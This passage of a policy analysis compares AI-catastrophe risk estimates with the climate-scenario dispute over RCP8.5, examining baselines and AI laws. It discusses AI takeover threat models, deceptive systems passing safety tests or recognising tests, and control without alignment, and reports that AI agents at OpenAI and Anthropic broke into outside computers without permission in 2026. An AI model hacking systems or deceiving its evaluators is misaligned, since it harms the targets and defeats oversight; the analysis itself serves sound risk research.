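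Tegmark's evidence also covers only part of the chain of events that would lead to catastrophe. He and three graduate students had studied recursive scalable oversight, a proposal for controlling superintelligence in which people use AI systems to help supervise more capable ones. He said that it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That figure estimates how often one technique fails when somebody relies on it. It doesn't cover whether a company would launch a system on that basis or whether a regulator would stop it, both of which depend on human behaviour. He also gave no matching figure for a world that has the regulator, so nobody can work out from his answer how much the regulator would help.

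Ball put the risk at under 1%, perhaps 0.01%, if no one adds further regulation. He meant the risk that AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people, which is a narrower outcome than Tegmark's loss of control. But he also assumed that far more people would respond. He suspected that if a model seemed able to overthrow the US government, the leading companies would withhold it and call the government. He complained that people treat AI like a meteor about to hit society, "assuming we will just remain in place and do nothing".

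The two men could therefore agree about the conditional risk and still give very different estimates of the overall risk. Suppose there is a made-up 0.5% chance that a company releases a superintelligence it can't control. Even if that release led to disaster 90% of the time, the overall risk would be 0.45%, which is within Ball's 1%. In fact they also disagreed about the technology, since Ball said he had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would happen.

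Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have released it either if they had known what it did. A company can hold back a dangerous model only if it recognises the danger, and Cotra's argument depends on the same point.

Ball's evidence for adaptation was a thought experiment. If he had shown people today's AI tools five years earlier, he said, they would have expected the end of elections and of software engineering, and neither has happened. This is some reason to think forecasters underrate adaptation. However, the tools spread over several years and people could watch their effects, so the example is weaker evidence about a danger that stays hidden until it is too late to respond.

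### Estimates that count on people to respond

Shah gave his best-known estimate in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the interviewers asked how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He answered 80 to 90%, then settled on about 90%, though he said this felt too confident.

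In his "default" world, many people are already trying to prevent disaster. AI researchers notice problems and fix the underlying causes, not just the symptoms. The institutions that build AI are careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. This world lacks only the extra work of longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's long-term future and who made up much of the AI safety field. It has the same form as the "no-action" baseline that American regulators use.

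Shah's example of researchers responding to a problem was the large amount of work on fairness they did after AI systems were found to be treating some groups unfairly. He added that companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his claim that researchers react to a fault once they see it, but it gives no reason to expect companies to pause deployment.

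Shah also rejected something close to Cotra's racing assumption. When an interviewer suggested that competition would push people to build more powerful AI despite safety failures, he said this seemed "somewhat untrue". Unlike nuclear weapons, which a country can use to threaten a rival, an AI that destroys humanity also destroys whoever built it. He also didn't expect the race to have a clear finish line, because capabilities would keep improving and a slight lead would not give anyone control of the world.

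His most important assumption was that AI would improve gradually. If the best system went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70% or more, though he had little confidence in that number. A sudden jump is dangerous because it leaves no time for the corrections his optimism relied on.

His two figures imply that he put the chance of such a jump at no more than about 14%. It would be 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%, if the whole 10% risk came from sudden jumps, and lower if some of the risk came from gradual progress. Someone who shares his other views but gives a sudden jump a 50% chance should put the risk at 35% or more.

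His 10% also excludes some outcomes this report counts as AI catastrophe. It covers only extinction caused by AI systems that work against humans. He thought it "totally possible" that people would instead hand over more and more of the economy to AI until they no longer controlled the future.

The condition on Shah's 90% estimate changed as other people repeated it. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, an online post about the interview, found three versions. The interviewer had asked about a world without additional work "by us". AI Impacts summarized this as no additional intervention "from current longtermists". The post gave a 90% chance that AI will be safe "without additional intervention", and didn't say by whom. A reader could easily conclude that AI will probably be safe even if nobody does anything, which Shah never claimed. "Business as usual" lost its qualifications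 in much the same way, although in Shah's case the shortened version makes the danger look smaller.

The philosopher Toby Ord goes further than Shah and counts everybody's likely response. His book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, over the next century. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives his estimates as one in ten for AI and roughly one in six for all risks together. Both estimates assume that people will recognise the danger and take significant steps to reduce it. If they ignore it and carry on with business as usual, he thinks the total risk is about one in three.

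Ord's one in six is therefore a best-estimate forecast. It already includes the action he expects, and it will prove too low if people do less. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020) quotes him as putting the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years" at about one in six. Most people who hear this without an explanation will probably misunderstand it. They could reasonably suppose that one in six is the risk if nobody acts, and that acting would lower it.

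The doubling applies to all the risks combined, so Ord's one in ten for AI can't simply be doubled to give a risk of one in five without a response. Serious effort might help more against pandemics than against AI, or the other way round. It also isn't certain what the one in ten covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, points out that Ord discusses several dangers from AI. His figure could include all of them or only some, with the rest either negligible or left without an estimate.

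Ord has since distinguished between causal and evidential changes in climate risk. The causal change came from people responding to the threat and bringing emissions below what they would have been with business as usual, which lowered the risk. The evidential change came from scientists narrowing the range for climate sensitivity, which made extreme warming look less likely without changing the climate.

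The dispute over RCP8.5 is partly about how much of the improvement in the outlook came from changes in the world and how much came from better evidence. Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate that about two-fifths came from changes in the world and the rest from better evidence. The same question will arise if estimates of AI risk fall. Earlier warnings may have been accurate if the estimates fall because companies adopted better safety methods, but if they fall because researchers find that training rarely produces long-term goals, the danger was always smaller than people thought.

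### Numbers without a baseline

Other warnings use the word "default" without clearly defining it. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenarios *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) summarizes his view that superintelligence will probably arrive within a few years and that "none of the default paths through it are safe". Rodriguez, who interviewed him, reports that he expects the default trajectory to lead to an AI takeover.

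Kokotajlo's alternative is a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down, be transparent and spread AI widely. "Default" presumably means a world without that deal, but governments in that world could still adopt many other policies, such as licensing AI companies or ordering one to stop after an accident. Kokotajlo is making a forecast if he expects these policies to fail, but describing a current-policies baseline if he has set them aside. The two require different evidence.

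Many well-known estimates come with even less information about what they assume. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. He said that such numbers are "all just gut feelings" and that there is no really good way to estimate them. As Digital Watch reports it, the figure has no condition attached, so it could be the risk if governments do nothing more or the risk after everything he expects them to do. Tegmark also mentioned no condition when he told Shapira that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had talked about a risk of 15 to 25%.

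Two people can give the same probability of AI catastrophe and mean different things by it. Suppose both say 20%, and both think a serious response would halve the risk and will probably happen. One means the risk without the response, so her forecast is about 10%. The other has already counted the response, so he thinks the risk without it is about 40%. His estimate is about twice hers with or without the response, but a survey that asked for a single number would record them as agreeing.

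### The baselines side by side

The table puts each estimate into the terms used for climate scenarios.

| Who and when | What stays fixed | What may respond | Figure | Kind of future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | Companies race; the training method; safety work covers only visible faults | Companies retrain models that visibly misbehave | Takeover more likely than not | No-policy baseline with little spontaneous response |
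| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Somebody builds superintelligence with roughly current methods | Anyone beforehand; nothing helps afterwards | Everyone dies | None of the four; a conditional claim |
| Tegmark to Shapira, 2025 | No licensing regulator for AI | He doesn't specify | Over 90% for loss of control | Current-policies baseline |
| Ball to Shapira, 2025 | No additional regulation | Companies and society in general | Under 1%, perhaps 0.01%, for takeover with mass deaths | Current-policies baseline with strong spontaneous response |
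| Shah to AI Impacts, 2019 | No extra effort by longtermists | AI researchers and the institutions building AI | About 10% for extinction by AI working against humans | Best-estimate forecast minus one group's work |
| Ord in AlterNet, 2020 | Nothing | Everyone, as far as he expects them to | 1 in 10 for AI; about 1 in 6 for all risks | Best-estimate forecast |
| Ord, without a serious response, 2020 | People carry on as they are | Very little | About twice as high for all risks | Closest to a current-policies baseline |
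| Hinton in Digital Watch | No condition given | No condition given | 20% within 20 years for catastrophic harm | Unclear |

The figures also refer to different outcomes and periods. Ord's cover a century and Hinton's covers 20 years, while Shah's has no end date. Averaging the column would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning, even if all the authors were equally well informed.

Ord is the only one in the table who estimates the same risk with and without a serious response. He puts the total across all risks at one in three without a serious response and one in six with the response he expects, so he thinks that response lowers the total by about 17 percentage points. A government deciding how much to spend on reducing AI risk would need the same comparison for AI alone, which none of these estimates provides.

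## Whether claims of AI catastrophe by default repeat the RCP8.5 mistake

Critics of AI risk estimates could borrow the case against RCP8.5. Their argument would run as follows:

1. High estimates of AI catastrophe are conditional on a world that takes no special measures against it.
2. That world is improbable, because companies, users and governments respond to danger.
3. People nonetheless offer these estimates, or read them, as what to expect.
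4. The estimates therefore overstate the risk on a realistic baseline.

This argument combines points that different people have made separately. Dean Ball made the second point when he complained that people picture society standing still while AI arrives. Stefan Schubert comes closest to the whole argument with what he calls "sleepwalk bias", the habit of predicting that people won't try to stop a coming disaster. He suggests that people who study existential risk may have this bias, but he doesn't mention RCP8.5. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* takes up his idea and recommends that forecasters make more conditional predictions.

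### What existing comparisons say

Several writers have compared climate change with AI, mostly to make other points. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts both in a long series of predicted technological apocalypses and remarks that civilisation has survived so far. The series shows how easily such predictions spread, but it is a poor guide to how often they are right, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Palladium also accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

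*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares the claims of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. Its author trusts the climate scientists but finds the AI researchers' claims more like the evangelicals'. This criticism concerns the AI researchers' evidence, so it would apply even if they had chosen a perfect baseline.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, offers the most practical comparison. It argues that campaigners turned the 1.5°C target into a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, they had to explain that the cause was not lost. The essay describes a similar fixation in arguments about when human-level AI will arrive. It also suggests that AI may be easier to govern, because only a handful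 of companies build the most advanced systems, while billions of people emit greenhouse gases. But people claim that AI could cure cancer, which nobody claimed of fossil fuels, so the essay finds the case for restraint harder to make for AI.

Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* describes the main similarity as political. Dahlgren suspects that workable solutions to both problems exist but that the political will to adopt them is missing. None of these comparisons addresses whether AI researchers have chosen an unrealistic baseline.

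### Matching the parts

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord breaks the harm from climate change into three steps: how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes, and how much damage the warming does. Each has a rough counterpart in AI. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

| Climate | AI |
|---|---|
| Emissions | How fast companies build more capable systems, and how much effort goes into safety |
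| Climate sensitivity | How hard it is to align a very capable system |
| Damage from a given amount of warming | What a misaligned system could do to humanity |

Critics of RCP8.5 objected to its emissions, saying that it assumed too much coal and too little progress in clean energy. They did not argue that the climate reacts less strongly to carbon dioxide than scientists think. The equivalent criticism of an AI estimate is that it overestimates how quickly companies will advance or how much they will neglect safety. Saying that alignment will turn out to be easy is a different criticism, closer to arguing that climate sensitivity is low.

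Correcting the emissions scenario may still leave much of the danger. Ord says a lot of the existential risk from climate change came from the possibility that the climate is highly sensitive to carbon dioxide. For about forty years, scientists gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, with roughly a one in six chance that the true value was higher. The IPCC has since narrowed that range, and now puts the chance of a value below 5°C at 95%. AI researchers have no comparable range for the difficulty of alignment.

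The analogy is imperfect because safety effort belongs in two rows of the table. Repealing a climate law does not change how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but AI developers choose how to train their systems, and a better method could make a hard alignment problem easier.

The reconstructed argument also draws on only one side of the climate dispute. Liebreich thinks RCP8.5 was implausible from the day it was developed because its assumptions about energy were wrong. An AI baseline that becomes improbable because people heed the warnings is closer to the "averted" account of RCP8.5, since the original estimate could have been correct for a world that ignored the warnings.

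### An estimate with the responses separated out

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and split his own estimate into stages. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, restates the stages in a rebuttal, in words the blogger agreed were accurate. The blogger sees five ways to avoid catastrophe and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

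- 10% that nobody ever builds AI that could decide to seize power.
- 70% that ordinary training on human feedback makes such AI safe enough.
- 70% that researchers invent better alignment methods and developers use them.
- 60% that people catch AI systems doing something frightening, shut them down and ban them worldwide until they can be made safe.
- 20% that AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity.

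A catastrophe happens only if all five fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

That is 2.6%, or about one in 39. Better methods and a worldwide shutdown are the two deliberate responses. Without them, the calculation becomes:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22

The blogger's risk without the two responses is therefore about 22%, more than eight times his forecast. Anyone who shared his beliefs and told the public to expect 22% would be repeating the RCP8.5 mistake. The 22% still includes some response. Harms learned from the blogger that the 10% chance of nobody building such AI includes the possibility of a global ban, and companies will train on human feedback anyway because they want useful products.

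We can use the same numbers to separate the effect of the responses from that of the technical assumption. Suppose ordinary training never makes a powerful system safe, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and everything else stays the same.

| | With the blogger's two responses | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training has a 70% chance of working | 2.6% | 22% |
| Ordinary training never works | 8.6% | 72% |

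On the blogger's numbers, changing the technical assumption multiplies the risk by 3.3 and removing the responses multiplies it by 8.3, so the baseline matters more than the technical question. But the 8.6% figure is probably too low, because it assumes that better methods would still have a 70% chance of success if ordinary training were hopeless.

Harms makes a more general version of this objection. Yudkowsky calls it the "multiple stage fallacy" to make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. Harms shows that the same method can also make catastrophe look likely. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and we make the modest-seeming assumption of a 99% chance of survival each year, multiplying gives a 63% chance that everyone dies.

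One way to commit the fallacy is to learn too little from each failure. As an invented example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary training fails 5% of the time and better methods fail 10% of the time. If it is hard, the rates are 55% and 50%. Each approach fails 30% of the time on average, as in the blogger's estimate. But once ordinary training has failed, there is a 92% chance that alignment is hard, and the chance that better methods will also fail rises to about 47%. This raises the overall risk from 2.6% to 4.0%.

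The blogger replies that he did condition each stage on the failure of the others. Harms doubts that he adjusted enough and thinks he left out other routes to disaster. People could use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, which the blogger separately gives an 8% chance. Humanity could also lose control gradually, as people who rely on AI outcompete those who don't. The 2.6% therefore covers only part of the risk from AI, even by the blogger's own estimates.

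### Which measures the estimates leave out

The first step of the argument applies well to Cotra's scenario, in which companies race and take only obvious precautions, but poorly to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. RCP8.5 assumed an unusual combination of high population growth, slow technical progress and heavy coal use. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim assumes only that somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They do not think ordinary safety work would change the outcome, so their claim covers a broad range of futures.

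Suppose a scientist claimed that one more degree of warming would kill everyone. Showing that RCP8.5 is improbable would not refute her, because RCP4.5 would be just as deadly. Her critics would have to show that people could survive one more degree. Similarly, critics of Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that current methods could produce a safe superintelligence, or that people will switch to better methods or stop in time.

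*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) takes a similar position and puts the condition in its title. It argues that training which judges only a system's behaviour is too imprecise to give the right goals to an AI system capable of original scientific work. Its default assumes no fundamental advances but allows ordinary safety research to continue.

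Harms separates three claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book: everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, humanity may plausibly build it that way, and people should stop until they have better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the first claim "an easy call", but they don't consider it easy to predict how soon anyone will build superintelligence. The accusation of an unrealistic baseline applies mainly to the second claim, which they state the most cautiously of the three.

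Harms describes his outlook as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up, and he objects when people lower their estimate of the risk because humanity might stop. His objection holds for anyone deciding whether to stop. A driver deciding whether to brake cannot reason that a crash is unlikely because he will probably brake, and a government deciding whether to ban superintelligence likewise needs to know the risk without a ban. But a passenger who only wants to know how likely a crash is should count the chance that the driver brakes, and most people who ask about the risk of AI catastrophe are in the passenger's position.

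### Whether people would respond in time

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a world that adapts to AI. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not imply that AI will have little effect. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They favour making society more resilient, so that it can better absorb harm when something goes wrong.

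In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their opponents at the AI Futures Project list the claims they dispute. Two are particularly relevant to how people would respond. One is that advanced AI will spread slowly, which would let people discover faults while the stakes were still low. The other is that control is enough without alignment, where control means restricting and monitoring a system so that it can't do serious harm even if it has the wrong goals. If both are correct, a good response could consist largely of what companies and regulators already do with other technologies.

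Narayanan and Kapoor describe a median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. Even if their description is accurate, it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely. If there were a 60% chance of a normal future and a 40% chance of disaster, the median outcome would still be normal.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, with each improvement speeding up the next. It thinks the resulting systems would make present judgments about what AI can't do irrelevant. This dispute is about capability growth, which corresponds to emissions in the climate comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's readership, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

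A more direct objection is that a deceptive system might give no usable warning. The AI in Cotra's story, for example, passes every safety test. Harms believes that no existing AI is aligned, and that today's systems mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real damage. If so, good behaviour now is little evidence of how a more powerful system would behave.

The blogger gives a 60% chance of a successful shutdown, which would require people to notice the dangerous behaviour, understand that it is a sign of something worse, and agree a worldwide ban before it is too late. If the three steps are equally likely to succeed, each needs a probability of about 84% to give 60% overall. Splitting up his estimate like this risks the multiple stage fallacy in the other direction, so the calculation shows only how much he has to assume to reach 60%. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect any warning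 to come from a much weaker system, in which case people might respond to the particular accident and carry on building superintelligence.

COVID-19 gives mixed evidence about how people react to a warning. Ord had written that a clear and present danger would unite humanity, and says this happened for a few months before the response became polarised. Biosecurity experts expected governments to spend too much on preparing for the next pandemic and then lose interest, but spending was disappointing from the start in Britain and even worse in the United States. The technical response was much better than expected. Ord writes that vaccines had typically taken decades to develop and that experts expected one for COVID-19 to take at least a couple of years, but researchers had several ready within a year.

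If this record applies to the blogger's estimate, it would support more confidence in better alignment methods than in a worldwide shutdown. The comparison is limited because vaccine researchers could test their products on the virus they were fighting, while alignment researchers have no superintelligence to test their methods on and would not want one until they knew the methods worked.

*Notes from the other existential risk* gives Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the 2022 floods in Pakistan as examples of climate disasters that did not produce changes in proportion to the problem. The author cites Roman Krznaric's explanation that a crisis brings rapid change only when there are also disruptive movements and ideas ready to replace the old system. The author thinks AI governance has plenty of ideas but does not yet have a broad movement behind them.

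Incentives can also keep the people best placed to notice a danger from acting on it. In Ethics Unwrapped's summary, *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that many AI researchers and investors press ahead despite the risks because they stand to gain money and scientific glory, and because some enjoy difficult problems.

Companies may not adopt good solutions even if they exist. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who says that researchers know of about 40 measures that would remove much of the misalignment problem, and that none seems especially hard. In a footnote, she reports that he thinks an AI takeover is 40% likely. If he holds both views and his 40% is a forecast, he must expect companies to skip many of those measures.

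A world in which nobody reacts to AI is very unlikely. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, has "no business-as-usual scenario" on the grounds that even existing systems will transform society. It adds that many people underestimate how strongly society may resist, but warns that commercial and international rivalry encourages superficial safety measures. Workers could keep AI out of their offices while the companies building it did nothing more about misalignment. The second step of the argument is therefore right that people will respond in some way, but it doesn't show that they will respond in the way needed to prevent a takeover.

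### How conditions disappear in retelling

Examples of the third step are easy to find. In a *Time* article in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" was that everyone would die. The magazine *Skeptic* quoted the sentence in full and then asked, "How obvious is our coming collapse?" Yudkowsky's prediction depended on somebody building the system, but the question left out that condition.

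Dahlgren quotes Max Tegmark's estimate of over 90% with its condition intact. In the same paragraph, she says Yudkowsky seems to think that human-level AI "will inevitably kill everyone", although the title of his book makes the claim conditional by starting with "If". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes both the book and the scenario *AI 2027* as presenting superintelligence as "an imminent civilizational threat". "Imminent" is too strong for the book, since its authors don't consider the timing easy to predict.

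*AI 2027* is harder to classify. The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) says that the document "explores (or 'predicts')" the possibility of an AI explosion that ends in human extinction. The ambiguous wording is understandable, because the AI Futures Project publishes both forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities and how fast it will then improve, and a story in which these things happen. Readers can easily treat the story's ending as if it had the same authority as the forecasts.

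The climate scientist Robert Kopp raises a similar concern in the Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute's *Why Scientists Retired the Dire Climate Scenario Used for Over a Decade*. He considers both exploratory and predictive scenarios valuable, but says that they are used to answer different questions and that conflating them can distort public understanding.

These examples don't show how common the mistake is in writing about AI. They also differ from the climate case, because the designers of RCP8.5 did not offer it as a forecast, whereas Harms says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are all "very pessimistic". A reader who concludes that they expect disaster is right about their outlook, even if the book's main claim is conditional. There is a stronger case that readers have misread Cotra, who chose her assumptions as a starting point for discussion.

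Removing the condition can also make a forecast impossible to get right. Suppose the risk is 30% if governments don't act and 5% if they do, and they act only when experts publish a figure of 20% or more. If the experts publish 30%, governments act and the risk falls to 5%. If they publish 5%, governments don't act and the risk stays at 30%. Publishing either number makes it wrong. A forecast that gives both numbers with their conditions stays true whatever governments do. This is why the essay on self-defeating predictions favours conditional forecasts.

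### When a response is too small

If the first three steps are correct, some response is likely, the estimates leave it out, and people treat the estimates as forecasts. The estimates are then too high, but perhaps only slightly. If the likely response lowers the risk from 90% to 80%, the critics are right about the error, but correcting it should hardly change what anyone does.

Partial responses work better against climate change than they might against AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided reduces warming slightly, so a country that meets half its target still does some good. An AI takeover could be sudden and irreversible, in which case a safety measure that almost works may have the same result as no measure.

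The risk also depends on the number of systems. Harms points out that even if the great majority of superintelligent systems were aligned, a single rogue might be enough to cause a catastrophe if attack is much easier than defence. If companies built fifty systems capable of a takeover, and each independently had a 10% chance of attempting one and succeeding, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99%. If better safety work lowered the chance for each system to 2%, the total would still be 64%. To bring the total below 5%, the companies would have to make each system about a hundred times safer than it was at 10%.

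The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. Systems trained in similar ways would tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the total. Aligned systems might also help people stop a rogue one, and if defence is easy enough, the number of systems hardly matters.

Sudden failure would also remove one of the blogger's two responses, because there would be no near miss to prompt people to shut the system down. With his other figures unchanged, the risk rises from 2.6% to 6.5%. That is still well below 22%, because researchers can work on better methods before anything goes wrong.

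Correcting the baseline would not necessarily make the risk acceptable either. The blogger, whose estimate is 2.6%, calls himself "a rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject. He still thinks his readers are more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

### Tested and untested models

Climate scientists had a great advantage when they gave up RCP8.5, because they could replace the emissions assumptions and keep the physics. They had independent evidence of how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide. Ord notes that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming if everything else stayed the same. Feedbacks, such as changes in water vapour and clouds, are harder to estimate, but scientists can compare their models of them with observations.

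In AI risk, by contrast, nobody has observed a superintelligence, and researchers have no measured relationship between the amount of safety work and the chance of a takeover. They can test weaker systems, but they don't know how far the results will apply to stronger ones. Unlike the atmosphere, an AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* treats this kind of difference as a reason to trust climate scientists and distrust AI researchers. It is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of disaster, including Yudkowsky and Soares. But an optimist who gives ordinary training a 70% chance of making a superintelligence safe hasn't tested that number either. The contrast with climate science is also weaker for the worst outcomes, because scientists have tested their models of warming but not any model of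 how civilisation would collapse at 5°C.

Ignorance about the technical question does not make the risk small. Someone who gives equal weight to a 1% and a 90% chance that building superintelligence would cause catastrophe should put the chance at about 45%. If they also think there is an even chance that governments will prevent anyone from building it, the overall risk is about 23%. Better evidence about governments could move that figure anywhere between zero and 45%, and better evidence about alignment could move it to 0.5% or 45%, so correcting the baseline assumption about governments would settle only about half of their uncertainty.

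## What a current-policies baseline for AI would contain

A current-policies baseline would count the measures against AI's dangers that governments and AI companies already have in force. Climate analysts have built such baselines for years, and most of the steps they use also work for AI.

### How climate analysts do it

Analysts building a current-policies baseline start by listing the measures in force on a stated date. Climate Action Tracker counts policies a government has "implemented or enacted" (*What is CAT?*). The IEA's Current Policies Scenario is stricter, and includes only measures written into legislation and regulation, not those that governments have merely announced (*Global Energy and Climate Model*, 2025). For the 2026 edition, the IEA set the cut-off at August 2026.

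The next step is to judge whether governments will carry out the measures. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* estimates what emissions would be if all current policies were fully implemented, which is a generous assumption because a government can pass a law without funding the inspectors to enforce it. The IEA scenario allows for weak institutions and shortages of infrastructure or money, which slow the spread of new technology.

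Suppose a law closes a coal power station ten years early, and the station emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If clean power replaces it, the law saves 50 million tonnes. An analyst who sees an 80% chance that the government will enforce the closure would count an expected saving of 40 million tonnes.

Analysts then extend the measures into the future without adding new ones, which can be difficult because many policies have an end date. In the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, a subsidy that expires in 2030 stops then. *IEA's World Energy Outlook 2025 (Part 2)* (Nakayama and Sugiyama, 2025) contrasts this with the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes that governments renew such measures and continue at a similar pace. That scenario also includes policies that governments have formally put forward but not yet adopted.

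Finally, analysts add the national projections together into a global pathway. Climate Action Tracker's *Global emissions and temperature* describes how the project does this, with an upper and a lower version where the national figures are uncertain. The project's *Emissions Pathways* gives 2.7°C of warming as the median of the two versions for current policies.

Other groups get different answers to the same question. A chart in SRM360's *Longer-term emissions projections under current policies* shows several well-known projections, ranging from 2.6 to 2.9°C of warming in 2100. The models in *Climate policy implications for global emission pathways* give 2.6 to 3.4°C. A current-policies baseline therefore requires considerable judgment, even for a measurable gas.

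A careful analyst also tests what happens if governments weaken their policies. This is realistic: Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) reports that the United States had rolled back climate policies and was leaving the Paris Agreement. In the newest set of climate scenarios, the "high" scenario is such a test.

The IEA warns against reading its scenario as "business as usual", because clean technology is already spreading where it makes economic sense and would keep spreading under business as usual.

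### Laws that bind AI companies

The European Union has the broadest law. Its AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Since August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

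For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Enforcement has only just begun. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes a change from the previous year's "very cooperative" supervision in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A request can reveal that a company has neglected its duties, but it doesn't make a model safer until somebody acts on the answer. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement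 powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Simply counting AI laws would overstate how much they protect against catastrophe. On 2 December 2026 the EU began banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban addresses a serious harm, but it has almost no bearing on whether humans keep control of AI. The same is largely true of the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

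In the United States, California, Illinois and New York have laws aimed at frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. As signed, it requires these large companies to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employee whistleblowers.

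SB 53 is weaker than its sponsors first wanted. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) describes how legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. During 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' computers without permission. The law did not cover the first case to become public, a hack by OpenAI's agents in July (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

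OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A baseline would include the law as it stands and leave out the amendments OpenAI wants. The law's effect will also depend on how California implements it, which the state is still deciding. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines those choices.

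California's most forceful action over the July hack uses much more general laws. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

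Other authorities have also applied general laws to AI companies. Florida has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards. These general laws belong in the baseline because they already bind AI companies. But if a court rules in 2027 that releasing or testing a dangerous model is a public nuisance, the law will become stricter without a legislative vote. An analyst has to decide whether that counts as a new policy.

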